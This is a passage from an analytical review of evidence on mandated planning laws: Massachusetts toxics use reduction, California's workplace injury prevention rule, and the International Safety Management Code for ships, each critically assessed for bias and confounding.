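The TRI has similar thresholds, so the 30% extra reduction estimated for the 14 states with planning laws may partly reflect plants that merely stopped reporting. This would bias the comparison only if plants under planning laws dropped out more often than others, which is plausible where dropping out also exempts them from writing a plan. The size of any such bias is hard to estimate from Massachusetts because the average plant there reported releases of about 23,000 pounds in the 1990s, compared with 166,000 pounds elsewhere.

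Massachusetts has since lowered some thresholds, which gives another way to judge how much the old ones left out. When the threshold for lead fell to 100 pounds in 2001, the number of plants reporting it rose from 15 to 152, but the reported amount rose by less than 2%. The plants below the old threshold apparently used very little lead.

A low reporting threshold also limits how much chemical use can drop out of the records when plants fall below it. Since 2008, plants have had to report trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent that causes cancer, if they use more than 1,000 pounds. That year 27 plants reported using 536,000 pounds, and in 2024 six plants reported 30,000 pounds. Even if the other 21 plants all still used just under 1,000 pounds, they would account for only 21,000 pounds of a fall of more than 500,000. Most of the fall was therefore a real drop in use, whatever its cause.

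### Closures, other rules and the national trend

The number of reporting plants has fallen 42% from its peak of 728 in the early 1990s. Of the 26 plants that left the records between 2023 and 2024, 13 had cut their use below a threshold and nine had closed. One no longer had enough employees to be covered, and the state was taking action against the other three for failing to report.

Much of the fall in reported use came from one closure. Styrolution, a plastics producer, accounted for more than a quarter of all reported use in 2007 and stopped operating in Massachusetts in 2014. A quarter of the 2007 total is 198 million pounds, nearly half of the unadjusted fall in use between 2007 and 2024. Use at the other plants fell by at most 37%, compared with the official figure of 53%.

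Adjusting for production doesn't correct for this. Plants report their own production ratios, and a closed plant files no report, so its chemicals leave the total but its lost output probably never enters the production index. In 2015, the first full year after the closure, reported use fell by 26% while the index fell by only 1%. (It had fallen by 9% the year before, perhaps partly because Styrolution was winding down.)

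A shift between industries could mislead in a similar way. Suppose one plant uses 100 pounds of solvent and doesn't grow, while another uses one pound and doubles both its output and its solvent use. Neither has become more efficient, but if the index gives both plants equal weight, production has risen by 50% and adjusted use appears to have fallen by about a third. The error disappears only if the index weights each plant by the chemicals it uses.

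Closures are a weaker explanation for the fall in releases. On-site releases rose in the year after Styrolution closed, and over the whole period they fell much faster than use did.

Other governments' regulations are harder to rule out. The federal Pollution Prevention Act dates from 1990, the year the Massachusetts data begin, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that it had a significant effect on toxic releases across the country. Federal limits on toxic air pollution followed later in the decade, but they may matter less than expected. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* finds that plants in oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture made little or no additional reduction in response.

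Sometimes a planning law and a fixed standard work together. Massey describes a maker of audio and video equipment that began removing lead from its products in 2001 because of European Union limits on hazardous substances in electronics, and used its toxics plan to work out how. The company might well have found another way to comply with those limits if Massachusetts had never required a plan.

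As a rough comparison, toxic releases across the United States fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022 (EPA 2024), while on-site releases in the Massachusetts 2007 core group fell by 35%. The larger decline in Massachusetts is consistent with the law having some effect, but the state's mix of industries differs from the nation's, and other states have their own programs. TRI data cannot be used to make the same comparison for chemical use.

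### What the plants themselves report

In 2008 the Toxics Use Reduction Institute hired the consulting firm Abt Associates to survey all 561 plants that had reported for 2006. Of these, 196 (35%) replied. The firm also interviewed 18 of the respondents by telephone and put separate questions to planners who work for several plants.

Planning helped most in the first two cycles. About 70% of respondents said that plants always or usually found new ways to reduce toxics when they wrote their first plan. Later plans were less productive, although nearly all respondents said that they sometimes found something useful. In a 1997 evaluation sponsored by the state program, 67% of respondents reported saving money from their projects, compared with 41% in 2008. Both results suggest that plants were running out of cheap fixes.

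In 2008, the benefit respondents reported most often was managers paying more attention to environmental practices (55%), followed by better worker health and safety (51%). In 2007, one plant installed a bulk tank at the suggestion of workers who handled drums of caustic solution. The tank spared them from handling at least 2,500 drums a year and saved the plant $70,000 annually. The planning process obliges managers to ask workers for suggestions, though they could have done so without the law.

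When a project did not go ahead, respondents most often blamed technical problems (62%) and cost (55%). Customers were an obstacle for 45%. One plant could not replace cadmium because the US Department of Defense specified it for aircraft and parachute parts. Still, 39% of respondents had made capital investments to reduce toxics between 2000 and 2006, and about three-quarters of these investments cost less than $100,000.

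The survey probably overstates the program's benefits. Massey works at the institute that commissioned it, and plants that found planning useful were more likely to reply. The respondents resembled the full group in size and years of reporting, but electronics manufacturers made up 12% of the plants and only 3% of the replies. Many respondents did not know what their plants had spent or saved more than a year earlier, so their answers about a first plan written in the early 1990s may be unreliable. Plant managers who credited a project to the plan could also only guess whether the plant would have done it anyway.

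If planning becomes less useful with repetition, reductions should eventually stall. Dara O'Rourke and Eungkyoon Lee, whose 2004 study Massey discusses, predicted such a plateau once every willing company had acted and the rest were only filing paperwork. The 2007 core group fit that prediction between 2013 and 2017, when its adjusted byproduct barely changed. But by 2024 it had fallen by more than 40%, though a plant closure contributed to the drop in the last year.

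New technology may explain why some plants that had been planning for years still found improvements. One metal products company had been in the program since 1990 and bought sealed degreasing machines in 2001, which cut its use of trichloroethylene from more than ten tons a year to less than one. These machines had only become available in the late 1990s. A company that has to review its solvents every two years may be more likely to notice a new machine, but competitors not covered by a planning law could buy the same one.

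### New Jersey and Ontario

New Jersey also requires planning and collects data on chemical use. Its plants write a plan every five years and set their own goals. The plan stays at the plant, but the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection receives a summary, which the public can read, and a yearly progress report. The New Jersey Legislature proposed a statewide goal of cutting hazardous waste from production to half its 1987 level within five years of the first plans. Public scrutiny has been patchy. When the department published *Industrial Pollution Prevention in New Jersey* in 2004, it had gone more than seven years without publishing a detailed account of how plants used these chemicals.

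The most useful evidence is in the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Community Right to Know and Release and Pollution Prevention Report* (2012), which separates plants that reported every year from those that reported only in some years. After adjustment for production, waste fell by 54% among the roughly 400 plants in industries covered throughout 2000 to 2009, but by 29% among the 180 or so that reported every year. Without the petroleum industry, which dominates the totals, the figures are 47% and 22%.

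Nearly half of the apparent progress disappears when the same plants are followed throughout. The smaller figures probably understate what plants achieved, because they leave out any plant that eliminated its listed chemicals and no longer had to report. But the Massachusetts core groups, like New Jersey's larger group, are defined by industry rather than by individual plant, so their figures could be inflated in the same way.

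Ontario studied the Massachusetts law closely before passing its Toxics Reduction Act in 2009. Plants had to report how much of each toxic substance they used, created, released and put into products, and to write plans with options for reducing it. As in Massachusetts, they did not have to carry out the plans. In 2019 the province's legislature voted to repeal the law, effective at the end of 2021.

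The Ontario Ministry of the Environment, Conservation and Parks gave the government's reasons in *Repeal the Toxics Reduction Act, 2009 and all associated regulations*. It put the overall reduction at only 0.04% and argued that the law duplicated Canada's federal Chemicals Management Plan, which can compel companies to cut their use or release of a substance. Industry supported the repeal, while environmental groups and members of the public opposed it.

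*Premier Ford scraps Ontario toxics law* (2019), by the campaign group Environmental Defence, disputes that the law duplicated federal reporting rules. Other critics thought the province had given up too early. In *Should Ontario reduce toxins* (2019), Zarzour writes that 40% of reporting plants had said they intended to carry out at least one reduction. Opponents of scrapping the law also asked the ministry to strengthen it by setting reduction targets and bringing into force its unused powers to ban or label substances. The ministry replied that targets could burden plants unnecessarily and that the federal government was better placed to handle bans and labels.

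The 0.04% figure is weak evidence about what typical plants did. It combines substances used, created, released and contained in products, so a few very large users could dominate the total. In New Jersey, makers of petroleum and coal products accounted for 64% of all chemical use in 2009. If Ontario's total is similarly concentrated, dozens of metal shops could have halved their solvent use without noticeably changing the total. The ministry also doesn't mention any adjustment for production, and it published the figure as part of a campaign to cut regulation. The Massachusetts department, which calls its own program "a resounding success", has the opposite interest.

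Even so, a reduction that close to zero is hard to reconcile with the idea that planning reliably leads to large cuts. Widespread noncompliance does not explain the result, because the ministry reported consistently high compliance over the previous five years, meaning that most plants had produced the reports and plans the law required.

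## Inspection and injury records under workplace safety program laws

Researchers who study toxics planning laws can tell whether a plant filed its plan but seldom whether it followed it. The two are easier to separate under California's workplace safety rule, because since 1991 state inspectors have recorded separate violations for lacking a written safety program and for failing to do something the program requires, such as training workers. Employers without a written program had no worse injury records than others. After inspectors cited employers for failing to do what the program required, injuries fell by about 20%. But that estimate comes from a few dozen inspections, and regression to the mean may explain part of the drop.

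### California's rule

The rule requires nearly every employer in the state to write, carry out and maintain an "effective" Injury and Illness Prevention Program. *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a guide on San Francisco's city website, lists eight elements. An employer has to:

- name the person responsible for the program;
- make sure that workers follow safe practices;
- communicate with workers about safety, and let them report hazards without fear of reprisal;
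- inspect the workplace for hazards;
- investigate injuries and illnesses;
- correct hazards promptly;
- train workers and supervisors;
- keep records of the inspections and the training.

The employer decides what to look for, how to train people and how to fix what it finds. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, kept enforcing its fixed standards for machine guards, floors and other specific hazards, so any effect of the rule is in addition to the effect of those standards. California already had a weaker accident-prevention rule before 1991, and citations rose fourfold when the new rule replaced it.

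### What inspectors checked

*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011) is a study for the research institute RAND of inspections from 1991 to 2007 in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care. RAND published the final version in January 2012. The study leaves out construction and agriculture, two of the most dangerous industries, mainly because the researchers could not match the injury data to the inspections.

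Inspectors have to check the employer's safety program on almost every visit. They find a violation about 25% of the time, according to Insurance Journal (2012). In nearly every year, they have cited the safety program rule more often than any other. The violation is usually that the employer has no written program. Inspectors cited a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating injuries, in only about 5% of inspections.

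Specific failures were probably much more common than that. Senior Cal/OSHA officials told Mendeloff and colleagues that many inspectors asked to see the document and checked nothing else. Vendors sold ready-made programs that an employer could buy with little or no thought. Inspectors near the strict end of the range also cited about three times as many program violations per inspection as those near the lenient end. An employer with no citation may therefore have been neglecting its program too, which makes any difference between cited and uncited employers harder to detect.

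Employers had little reason to fear a citation, since the average fine was $125, according to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2*, and inspectors visited no more than 5% of manufacturing sites in any year. Workplaces usually had a written safety program by their second inspection. But inspectors found violations in the same percentage of first-time inspections in 2007 as in 1993, so the rule did not noticeably improve compliance among employers not yet inspected.

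### State fatality rates

Mendeloff and colleagues found no sign that workplace deaths fell faster in California than in other states, as they should have if the rule had made California much safer. Between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, California's construction fatality rate fell about as much as the average for large states. From 1992, when better national data begin, California's overall fatality rate at first rose relative to the rest of the country and improved only after 1998.

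California's rate of non-fatal injuries fell faster than the national rate after 1992, and in 1998 the federal agency OSHA cited this as evidence for safety program laws. But California cut its workers' compensation benefits sharply in 1993, which gave injured workers less reason to file a claim. The state also had an unusually deep recession in those years, and injuries tend to fall when firms hire fewer inexperienced workers. Deaths are a better measure because they are less likely to go unreported.

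The rule could still have a modest benefit that the fatality figures don't show. Cal/OSHA inspects 8,000 to 10,000 of the state's 700,000 or so workplaces a year and cites perhaps 500 of them for a specific failure. Even a large improvement at those 500 would not show up in a statewide death rate. The figures are better evidence against a broader effect, in which the rule led many employers to improve safety without being inspected.

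### Injury records before an inspection

If safety programs prevent injuries, employers without one should have worse injury records. Mendeloff and colleagues tested this with three sources of data: injury logs that OSHA collects, mostly from workplaces with at least 40 employees; insurers' claims records for firms with a single site; and the injury reports that California employers must send to the state through their insurers. Because many inspections follow a serious accident, their analysis of the logs compared each workplace's inspection result with its injuries in the two previous years. They assumed that an employer without a written program at the inspection had also lacked one in those years.

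Employers with no written program had slightly better injury records than others in both the logs and the insurers' data. The p-values in the full results are about 0.1, so if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The results give no sign that employers without a program have more injuries, but they don't establish that writing one is harmful.

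Under-reporting may have hidden a real difference. More than half of the citations for having no written program went to workplaces with fewer than 20 employees, and small employers report injuries less completely than large ones. But the insurers' data, which should suffer least from this problem, show the same pattern. Still, inspectors found an average of 5.6 violations of all kinds at workplaces without a written program and 2.3 at others, so the workplaces without one may well have been more dangerous than their injury records suggest.

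Employers that failed to do what the program requires had worse insurance records, most clearly for training and injury investigations. Insurers give each firm a rating, where 100 means average losses for its type of work. The odds of a training citation were about 20% higher for a firm rated 126 than for one rated 100, and the odds of a citation for not investigating injuries were about 40% higher. The state injury reports show no significant link, but about a quarter of the required reports are missing.

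This association does not establish that poor training caused the injuries. An employer that neglects training probably neglects maintenance too. Inspectors are also much more likely to cite a specific failure when investigating an accident, though Mendeloff and colleagues adjusted for the type of inspection.

### Injury rates after a citation

A more direct test is whether injuries fall after an inspector cites an employer and the employer fixes the problem. Mendeloff and colleagues compared the change in injury rates at cited workplaces with the change at other inspected workplaces. They assumed that cited employers complied, because Cal/OSHA finds in follow-up inspections that more than 90% do.

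The table gives their results from the OSHA injury logs, with estimates converted to percentages. The brackets give the number of inspections with that citation and the p-value. The full samples had 475 ordinary inspections and 441 accident investigations.

| What inspectors cited | Change after ordinary inspections | Change after accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| No written program | +16% (33; p = 0.26) | +9% (31; p = 0.55) |
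| Any other program violation | −20% (47; p = 0.07) | −10% (82; p = 0.31) |
| Failure to train | −36% (9; p = 0.08) | −23% (34; p = 0.07) |
| Failure to survey hazards | +2% (2; p = 0.98) | −48% (10; p = 0.01) |

The main result is the 20% fall after ordinary inspections in which inspectors cited something other than a missing document. (The draft gives 26% in places, but EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA's I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* gives 20% as the published figure.) The margin of error runs from a 36% fall to a 1% rise. The larger fall after training citations is based on only nine inspections.

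It is also unclear which failures produced the main result. Of the 47 inspections, nine involved training and two involved hazard surveys. The others must have involved different failures, which could include missing records of inspections or training, since the appendix defines the category broadly enough to cover them. If many of the 47 citations were for missing records, the contrast between paperwork and practice is weaker than it first appears.

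The researchers found no effect of any citation in the state injury reports. This is weaker evidence against the rule than it sounds, because they added 1 to each injury rate before taking its logarithm. If the rates are in injuries per worker, as averages of about 0.04 in the appendix suggest, a 20% fall would change this measure by less than 0.01. The standard error for ordinary inspections was about 0.02, so the test could easily have missed a fall of that size.

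### Other explanations for the fall

Regression to the mean is a serious concern here because inspectors do not choose their targets at random. State law requires Cal/OSHA to investigate most serious injuries, and the agency aims many of its planned inspections at firms whose insurance losses are at least 25% above average.

Mendeloff and colleagues left out the year of the inspection to exclude any accident that prompted it. They analysed accident investigations separately and gave them less weight, because managers often improve safety after a serious accident whether or not an inspector cites them. They compared cited workplaces only with other inspected workplaces, so that any general tendency for injuries to fall after inspections would cancel out.

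These precautions don't remove the problem if cited workplaces had a worse year before inspection than uncited ones, and the earlier test suggests they did. Employers with specific failures tended to have high injury rates before the inspection, while those without a written program tended to have low ones. Afterwards, injuries fell in the first group and rose, though not significantly, in the second. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The full results for the comparison after citations list no adjustment for starting injury rates. Regression to the mean could explain the whole 20% fall only if cited workplaces' injury rates in the year before inspection were about 25% above their usual level, relative to uncited workplaces. It probably explains some of the fall, but perhaps not all of it.

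Correcting other hazards could also have helped reduce injuries. Inspections that led to a training citation found an average of 1.2 serious violations, compared with 0.4 in other inspections. An employer that has to train its workers and put a guard on a saw may have fewer injuries because of the guard. The analysis adjusts for whether the inspection led to a penalty, but not for how many other hazards the employer had to correct.

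By contrast, better record-keeping after a citation could hide some of the benefit, as with toxic releases. Random selection would remove most of these doubts. California has randomly selected some of the workplaces it inspects, but not which employers it cites for neglecting their programs.

Even at face value, the direct benefit is small. Mendeloff and colleagues estimate that about 125 inspections a year in the industries they studied led to citations for specific failures. They calculate that these citations prevented between 36 and 120 injuries a year, depending on the size of the workplaces. That calculation uses their 26% estimate of the effect, and the published 20% estimate would give roughly 30 to 90. Neither range includes injuries prevented at employers that carried out their programs without being cited, and there may be thousands of such employers. Mendeloff told Insurance Journal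 that the effects were "real, but not very large".

Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use the rule more effectively by linking it to the hazards they find. An inspector who sees an unguarded machine would ask the manager why it had gone unnoticed under the safety program, and the employer would then have to fix both the machine and the program. British inspectors already do much the same with the risk assessments required of employers there. The visits would take longer, so the agency could make fewer of them.

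### Safety committees in Pennsylvania

A study of a voluntary program in Pennsylvania also found that the quality of compliance mattered. Since 1994 the state has given firms a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they set up a safety committee of managers and workers that meets certain criteria. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) compared participating firms with non-participants whose measured characteristics suggested they were about equally likely to join.

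Injury rates fell no more at participating firms than at the others. But in a sample of participants that the researchers audited, rates fell more at firms that complied well than at firms that complied poorly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the program probably prevents injuries at firms that carry it out, but that too few did so to produce an overall effect.

As in Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills, managers' commitment may explain why firms that complied well had better results. The lack of an overall effect gives some support to this explanation. If participants did no better on average than non-participants, but good compliers did better than poor ones, then the poor compliers may have done worse than firms with no committee. A neglected committee is unlikely to cause injuries, so part of the gap between good and poor compliers probably reflects differences between the firms themselves.

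Some of the Pennsylvania firms may have joined only for the discount, and a mandate would bring in firms with even less interest in safety. Among the roughly 500 audited firms, training committee members was the best predictor of improvement. Training also stood out in California, although firms that pay for training may differ from others in many ways.

### Comparisons between states

Several states besides California require safety programs. In *Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates*, Smitha, Kirk and colleagues (2001) compared injuries that caused lost or restricted workdays in manufacturing industries across 42 states from 1992 to 1997. They adjusted for industry, year, employer size, unemployment, union membership, workers' compensation rules and other factors.

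Laws that required written safety programs throughout an industry were associated with injury rates about 4% lower, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Laws requiring safety committees were associated with rates about 8% lower. Smitha and colleagues suggest that committees may reduce injuries more because they have to meet and discuss hazards, whereas an employer can write a safety program and not use it.

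The estimated effect of safety program laws depends heavily on the statistical model. Dropping the less important variables and allowing each law's effect to depend on the others raised the estimate to about 12% in states with no other type of safety law. In states that also required insurers to help employers prevent accidents, a safety program law made an additional difference of only about 3%.

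The study also compares injury levels across states without state fixed effects, which would control for permanent differences between states. Industries with more OSHA inspections had more injuries, presumably because inspectors go where injuries are common. Similarly, states may have adopted safety laws because they had many injuries, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. Of the 24 states that adopted some kind of workplace safety requirement between 1990 and 1997, 16 had injury rates above the national average.

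Mendeloff and colleagues make a more basic objection: a low reported injury rate may not mean that a state is safe. In construction, the states with the lowest fatality rates had the highest reported rates of non-fatal injury, and vice versa. In 1998 a Senate committee chairman asked OSHA why Washington, Hawaii and California had some of the country's highest injury rates if their safety program laws worked. All three also had some of the lowest fatality rates. If reporting differs as much in manufacturing, the laws that Smitha and colleagues linked to lower injury rates may instead be linked to poor reporting, and the states with those laws could even be more dangerous.

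It is also hard to say which states really had a mandate. Earlier studies disagreed, partly because several states passed laws but made no visible effort to enforce them. Smitha, Oestenstad and Brown explain in *State Workers' Compensation Reform & Workplace Safety Regulations* that states without their own OSHA program generally leave fines to the workers' compensation agency. Federal inspectors cannot enforce a state requirement that differs from the federal ones. The average effect across such states may be a poor guide to what a well-enforced law could achieve.

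### Reviews and newer rules

Reviews of the wider literature haven't settled the question. In 2007 Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed studies of both mandatory and voluntary safety management systems. Most studies reported favourable results, but the reviewers judged the evidence too weak and too varied to recommend for or against such systems. A 2010 review of safety training, which Mendeloff and colleagues cite, found only a handful of randomised studies, mostly in hospitals.

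*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a more recent systematic review, covers a Spanish study of prevention plans for companies with many accidents. Because the plans targeted these companies, regression to the mean is a concern here too. The reviewers also found it unclear whether the companies had carried out the plans as intended.

Norway has required employers to run a similar system, called internal control, since 1992. The main research there, by Per Øystein Saksvik and colleagues, tracked how far firms had put the system in place rather than its effect on injuries. The rule also applied to nearly every employer at once, which left no obvious group of uncovered firms for comparison.

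In January 2012 federal OSHA was planning a national version of California's rule, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (2012). Employers worried that a written list of hazards would help OSHA prove that they had knowingly broken the law, which carries much higher fines. But California inspectors had cited such "willful" violations only 31 times in more than 55,000 inspections. OSHA never issued the rule and instead published voluntary recommendations in 2016.

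Since July 2024, California has also required most employers to have a written plan for preventing workplace violence. Researchers could not yet repeat RAND's comparison for this rule, because they would need injury rates for two full years after an inspection.

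## Ship casualties before and after the International Safety Management Code

Since 2002, nearly every large ship in international trade has had to operate under a certified safety management system. The number of ships lost each year has fallen by almost 90% over three decades. Researchers have been unable to establish how much the law contributed, because it reached almost all ships within four years, while port inspections and ship design were also changing. Evidence from on board suggests that many crews complete the required paperwork without using it.

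### What the Code requires and who checks

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Safety Management Code in 1993 after a series of disasters. One was the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed nearly 200 people. Investigators found serious failings among the company's managers ashore. Earlier safety rules had dealt mainly with the ship and its equipment, but the Code also regulates the company that runs the ship.

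*The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Bhattacharya, 2012) describes the main duties under the Code. A company must write procedures for managing risks, maintaining its ships, handling emergencies and reporting incidents, and must audit and review the whole system. The company must also name a "designated person" ashore, who monitors safety on board and can go directly to top managers. The captain must get the crew to follow the procedures and must report any flaws in them. As under other planning mandates, the company decides what the procedures contain.

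The country where a ship is registered, known as its flag state, is legally responsible for enforcing the Code. It audits the company every year and each ship about every two and a half years, and a ship needs certificates from both audits to trade. Most flag states delegate these audits to classification societies, private organisations that shipowners also pay to certify hulls and engines. Inspectors in the ports a ship visits also check it briefly, and can detain it if they find serious problems.

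The Code took effect in two phases (IMO, *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code*, 2005). Passenger ships, tankers, bulk carriers and high-speed cargo craft had to comply from 1 July 1998. Other cargo ships, such as container ships, had to comply from 1 July 2002, as did mobile drilling rigs.

### Fewer lost ships but no fewer reported casualties

Four experts reviewed the Code in IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024). They report that the world lost about 200 ships a year three decades ago and 26 in 2023, the lowest number on record. But reported serious casualties, which include collisions, groundings, fires and engine breakdowns, rose 6%, from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023.

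Fleet growth makes both trends look worse than they are. Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo (2023) report in *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* that the world fleet grew by 63% over about two decades. The number of ships lost fell by 87%, but losses per ship fell by about 92%. Serious casualties rose between 2014 and 2023, but if the fleet grew at a steady pace, it was about 25% larger by the end of that period, so serious casualties per ship fell by around 15%.

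Better reporting could also hide a fall in serious casualties. A company can keep quiet about a small fire or a brief grounding, so the count depends on how many companies report them. In 2010, IMO made it compulsory for countries to report the more serious accidents. Total losses are the more reliable of the two measures because a lost ship is much harder to conceal.

Still, the gap between the trends is probably too large for reporting alone to explain. Mok and colleagues cite figures from Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping data firm, showing that casualties per ship barely changed between 2012 and 2020, while annual losses fell by 56%, from 132 to 58. (The firm evidently counts losses more broadly than the source of the figure of 26.) Ships were having accidents about as often but surviving more of them. Stronger hulls would produce that pattern. Better management should also prevent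 accidents, although the Code's emergency drills may have helped crews save damaged ships.

### Greek-flagged ships

*Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period* (Tzannatos and Kokotos, 2009) reports the most favourable before-and-after result. It covers 268 accidents to Greek-flagged ships that the Greek coast guard formally investigated between 1993 and 2006. Investigators held a person responsible for 63.9% of the accidents before the Code and 51.7% after it. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

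The number of accidents caused by people barely changed after the Code, although their share fell. Based on the percentages, people caused 76 of 119 accidents before the Code and 77 of 149 after it. The share fell because accidents with other causes, such as technical failures, rose from 43 to 72.

The later period was longer, however. If it began in mid-1998, human-caused accidents fell from about 14 to 9 a year, while other accidents rose slightly, from about 8 to 8.5. These annual rates are better evidence for the Code than the shares alone. A change in the number of Greek-flagged ships should have affected both kinds of accident, so it probably does not explain why only human-caused accidents fell.

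But the Code also requires companies to maintain their ships, so technical failures should have become rarer. The result also depends on investigators' judgement of who was ultimately responsible, and their standards may have changed over 14 years.

The improvement was confined to tankers and to ferries that carry vehicles. Among these ships the human-caused share fell from 84% to 55%, while among all others it hardly moved, from 49.3% to 48.7%. Most of the accidents in the second group involved bulk carriers, which came under the Code in 1998, just as tankers did. If the Code had reduced human error generally, bulk carriers should have improved too. (They may have done so while general cargo ships got worse, since Tzannatos and Kokotos do not separate the two.)

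Bhattacharya notes that large oil companies run their own inspections of the tankers they hire, which could explain the improvement among tankers. A later study of accidents on the Greek coast, which Mok and colleagues summarise, also found that human-caused accidents fell significantly up to 2011, but its author concluded that the Code had not worked satisfactorily.

### Korean ships and the world fleet

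Mok and colleagues used a longer series of accidents to Korean merchant ships, from 1989 to 2020. They divided it into four eight-year periods, with 1997 to 2004 as a transition. The table gives their weighted average number of accidents a year and the total number that the Korean authorities classed as "less serious".

| Period | Accidents a year (weighted) | "Less serious" accidents in the whole period |
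|---|---|---|
| 1989–1996 | 143.1 | 703 |
| 1997–2004 | 132.5 | 548 |
| 2005–2012 | 123.8 | 665 |
| 2013–2020 | 126.9 | 1,051 |

The weighted average fell by 11% from the first period to the last, but the differences between periods are not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Mok and colleagues conclude that the Korean fleet did not improve.

They found that accidents involving the world's merchant ships kept falling. The average annual number in IMO's casualty database was 34% lower in 2013–2020 than in 1997–2004, even without adjusting for the larger fleet. The Korean number, also unadjusted, was 57% higher.

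This contrast is misleading, because the world figures include only "serious" and "very serious" accidents, while the Korean figures also include "less serious" ones. The recent Korean increase was in "less serious" accidents, and excluding those, Korean accidents were stable or falling, much as they were elsewhere. Korean ships may have had more minor accidents after 2012, or their owners may have reported more of them.

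The world figures cannot show whether accidents were already falling before the Code took effect, because comparable data begin only a year earlier, in 1997. Countries send in their reports late, so the count for 2020 is too low. The most severe accidents, those involving a lost ship, a death or severe pollution, also tended to rise, although compulsory reporting may explain that.

Mok and colleagues also compared merchant ships with Korean fishing boats, which the Code does not cover. Merchant ships had significantly better trends than fishing boats in all three comparisons between periods. The fishing boats are the closest thing the study has to a comparison group, but they are a poor one because they do different work from cargo ships and, as Mok and colleagues acknowledge, social and economic changes affected the fishing fleet over those decades.

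The statistical test also exaggerates how certain the result is. Mok and colleagues ranked the eight years in each period by number of accidents, then compared the worst year in one period with the worst in the other, the second worst with the second worst, and so on, rather than matching calendar years. Pairing years by rank hides the ordinary variation between years that a test needs to take into account, so the differences look more consistent than they were.

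An earlier Korean study by Noh and Kim, which Mok and colleagues summarise, compared ships inside and outside the Code over the seven years from 1998 and found that casualties fell 12.1% among the ships the Code covered. A management rule could plausibly have an effect of that size, but the period was short and the two groups of ships differed in the same ways.

### Almost no ships left for comparison

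Mok and colleagues report that 178 countries have signed the convention that contains the Code, and that these countries' ships carry nearly 99% of international trade. The vessels outside the Code are mostly fishing boats, small craft and ships that never leave their own country's waters. Researchers therefore have no comparison group like the one Bennear used, which was states without planning laws.

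The Code's phased start may help get around this problem. From July 1998 to July 2002, tankers and bulk carriers had to comply while container ships did not. If the Code worked quickly, casualties should have fallen faster among tankers and bulk carriers in those four years, and container ships should have begun to catch up after 2002. A similar comparison may be possible in Korea, which extended the Code to domestic merchant ships between 2002 and 2004 in stages based on cargo and size. Mok and colleagues instead treat all those years as one transition period, and Tzannatos and Kokotos mention only the 1998 start.

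Even a careful study of the phases would have trouble isolating the Code's effect. Companies had known since the mid-1990s that the Code was coming, and those that ran both tankers and container ships had little reason to manage them differently. If container ships adopted the Code early, it would look less effective than it was. If something else made only tankers safer in those years, such as stricter checks by oil companies, the Code would look more effective than it was. Ship losses are also so rare that there might be too few in four years for a reliable estimate.

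Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in the workplace studies, because a return to normal after a few bad years could not produce a three-decade decline.

### Other reasons ships became safer

A decline that long leaves plenty of room for other causes:

- **Port inspections.** Countries now coordinate their inspections by region and target ships with poor records. Lloyd's List Intelligence reports that the detention rate fell from 3.7% in 2012 to 2.4% in 2019.
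- **Customers' inspections.** Oil companies set their own safety standards for the tankers they hire, partly because they did not trust certificates issued under the Code.
- **Design and construction.** Classification societies modernised their rules, and shipyards built to higher standards.
- **Fleet renewal.** Ships at least 23 years old accounted for 59% of the Greek accidents, so scrapping old ships may have prevented some losses.
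- **Training and technology.** IMO revised its rules on seafarers' training, and satellite and radio distress systems improved.
- **The freight market.** The state of the market can also affect safety on board, as Bhattacharya notes.

Some of these overlap with the Code. A port inspector who detains a ship for neglecting its safety management system is enforcing the Code, so any benefit comes partly from the inspection and partly from the Code.

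The expert group that carried out the 2005 assessment for IMO decided that it could not separate the Code's effect from that of other rules introduced around the same time, so it sent out questionnaires instead. Of the 3,109 people who replied, between 96% and 99% considered the Code useful, according to Bhattacharya. The group did not trust the result because it did not match the members' experience. They thought people who had benefited from the Code were the most likely to reply.

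### What accident investigators found

Accident reports give some idea of how safety management fails, but they cannot show how many accidents the Code prevented. Batalden and Sydnes (2014), in *Maritime safety and the ISM code*, studied 85 British investigation reports published between 2002 and 2010. Counting each ship in a collision as a separate case, they identified 478 causes across 94 cases. They matched each cause to the section of the Code that deals with it.

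The largest group of causes (28%) concerned crew and resources. Every crew member had the required certificates, but some could not operate the ship or its equipment safely. In one case the captain did not understand the principles of anchoring. Another 17% of causes concerned the company's duty to check its own system. Mostly, managers had not noticed that crews were departing from procedures.

In accidents serious enough to investigate, crews' routine violations of procedures or regulations made up 12.6% of causes, about twice the share from companies' failure to write a procedure (6.5%). The most common violation was failing to post a lookout at night.

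The 2024 study for IMO found a similar pattern in 65 accident reports from around the world. Crews had not followed written procedures in 26 (40%), and procedures were missing in 11 (17%). The panel describes a car carrier whose safety management system was in good order on paper but not in use when the ship ran aground.

The panel also found that failings in safety management contributed to 53 of the 65 accidents. This is weak evidence about accidents in general, because the panel had selected nearly all the reports by searching for the phrases "safety management system" or "International Safety Management". In 50 cases its analysts thought an inspector could have found the failing beforehand, though they were only fairly confident in 13 of these. They were also judging after the accidents, when failings are easier to see.

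Neither study has a comparison group of ships that had no accident. If crews ignore procedures on 40% of uneventful voyages too, ignoring them may not cause accidents. Batalden and Sydnes also decided for themselves which section of the Code each cause fell under, and the Code is broad enough to cover almost anything that goes wrong on a ship.

### Audits and port inspections

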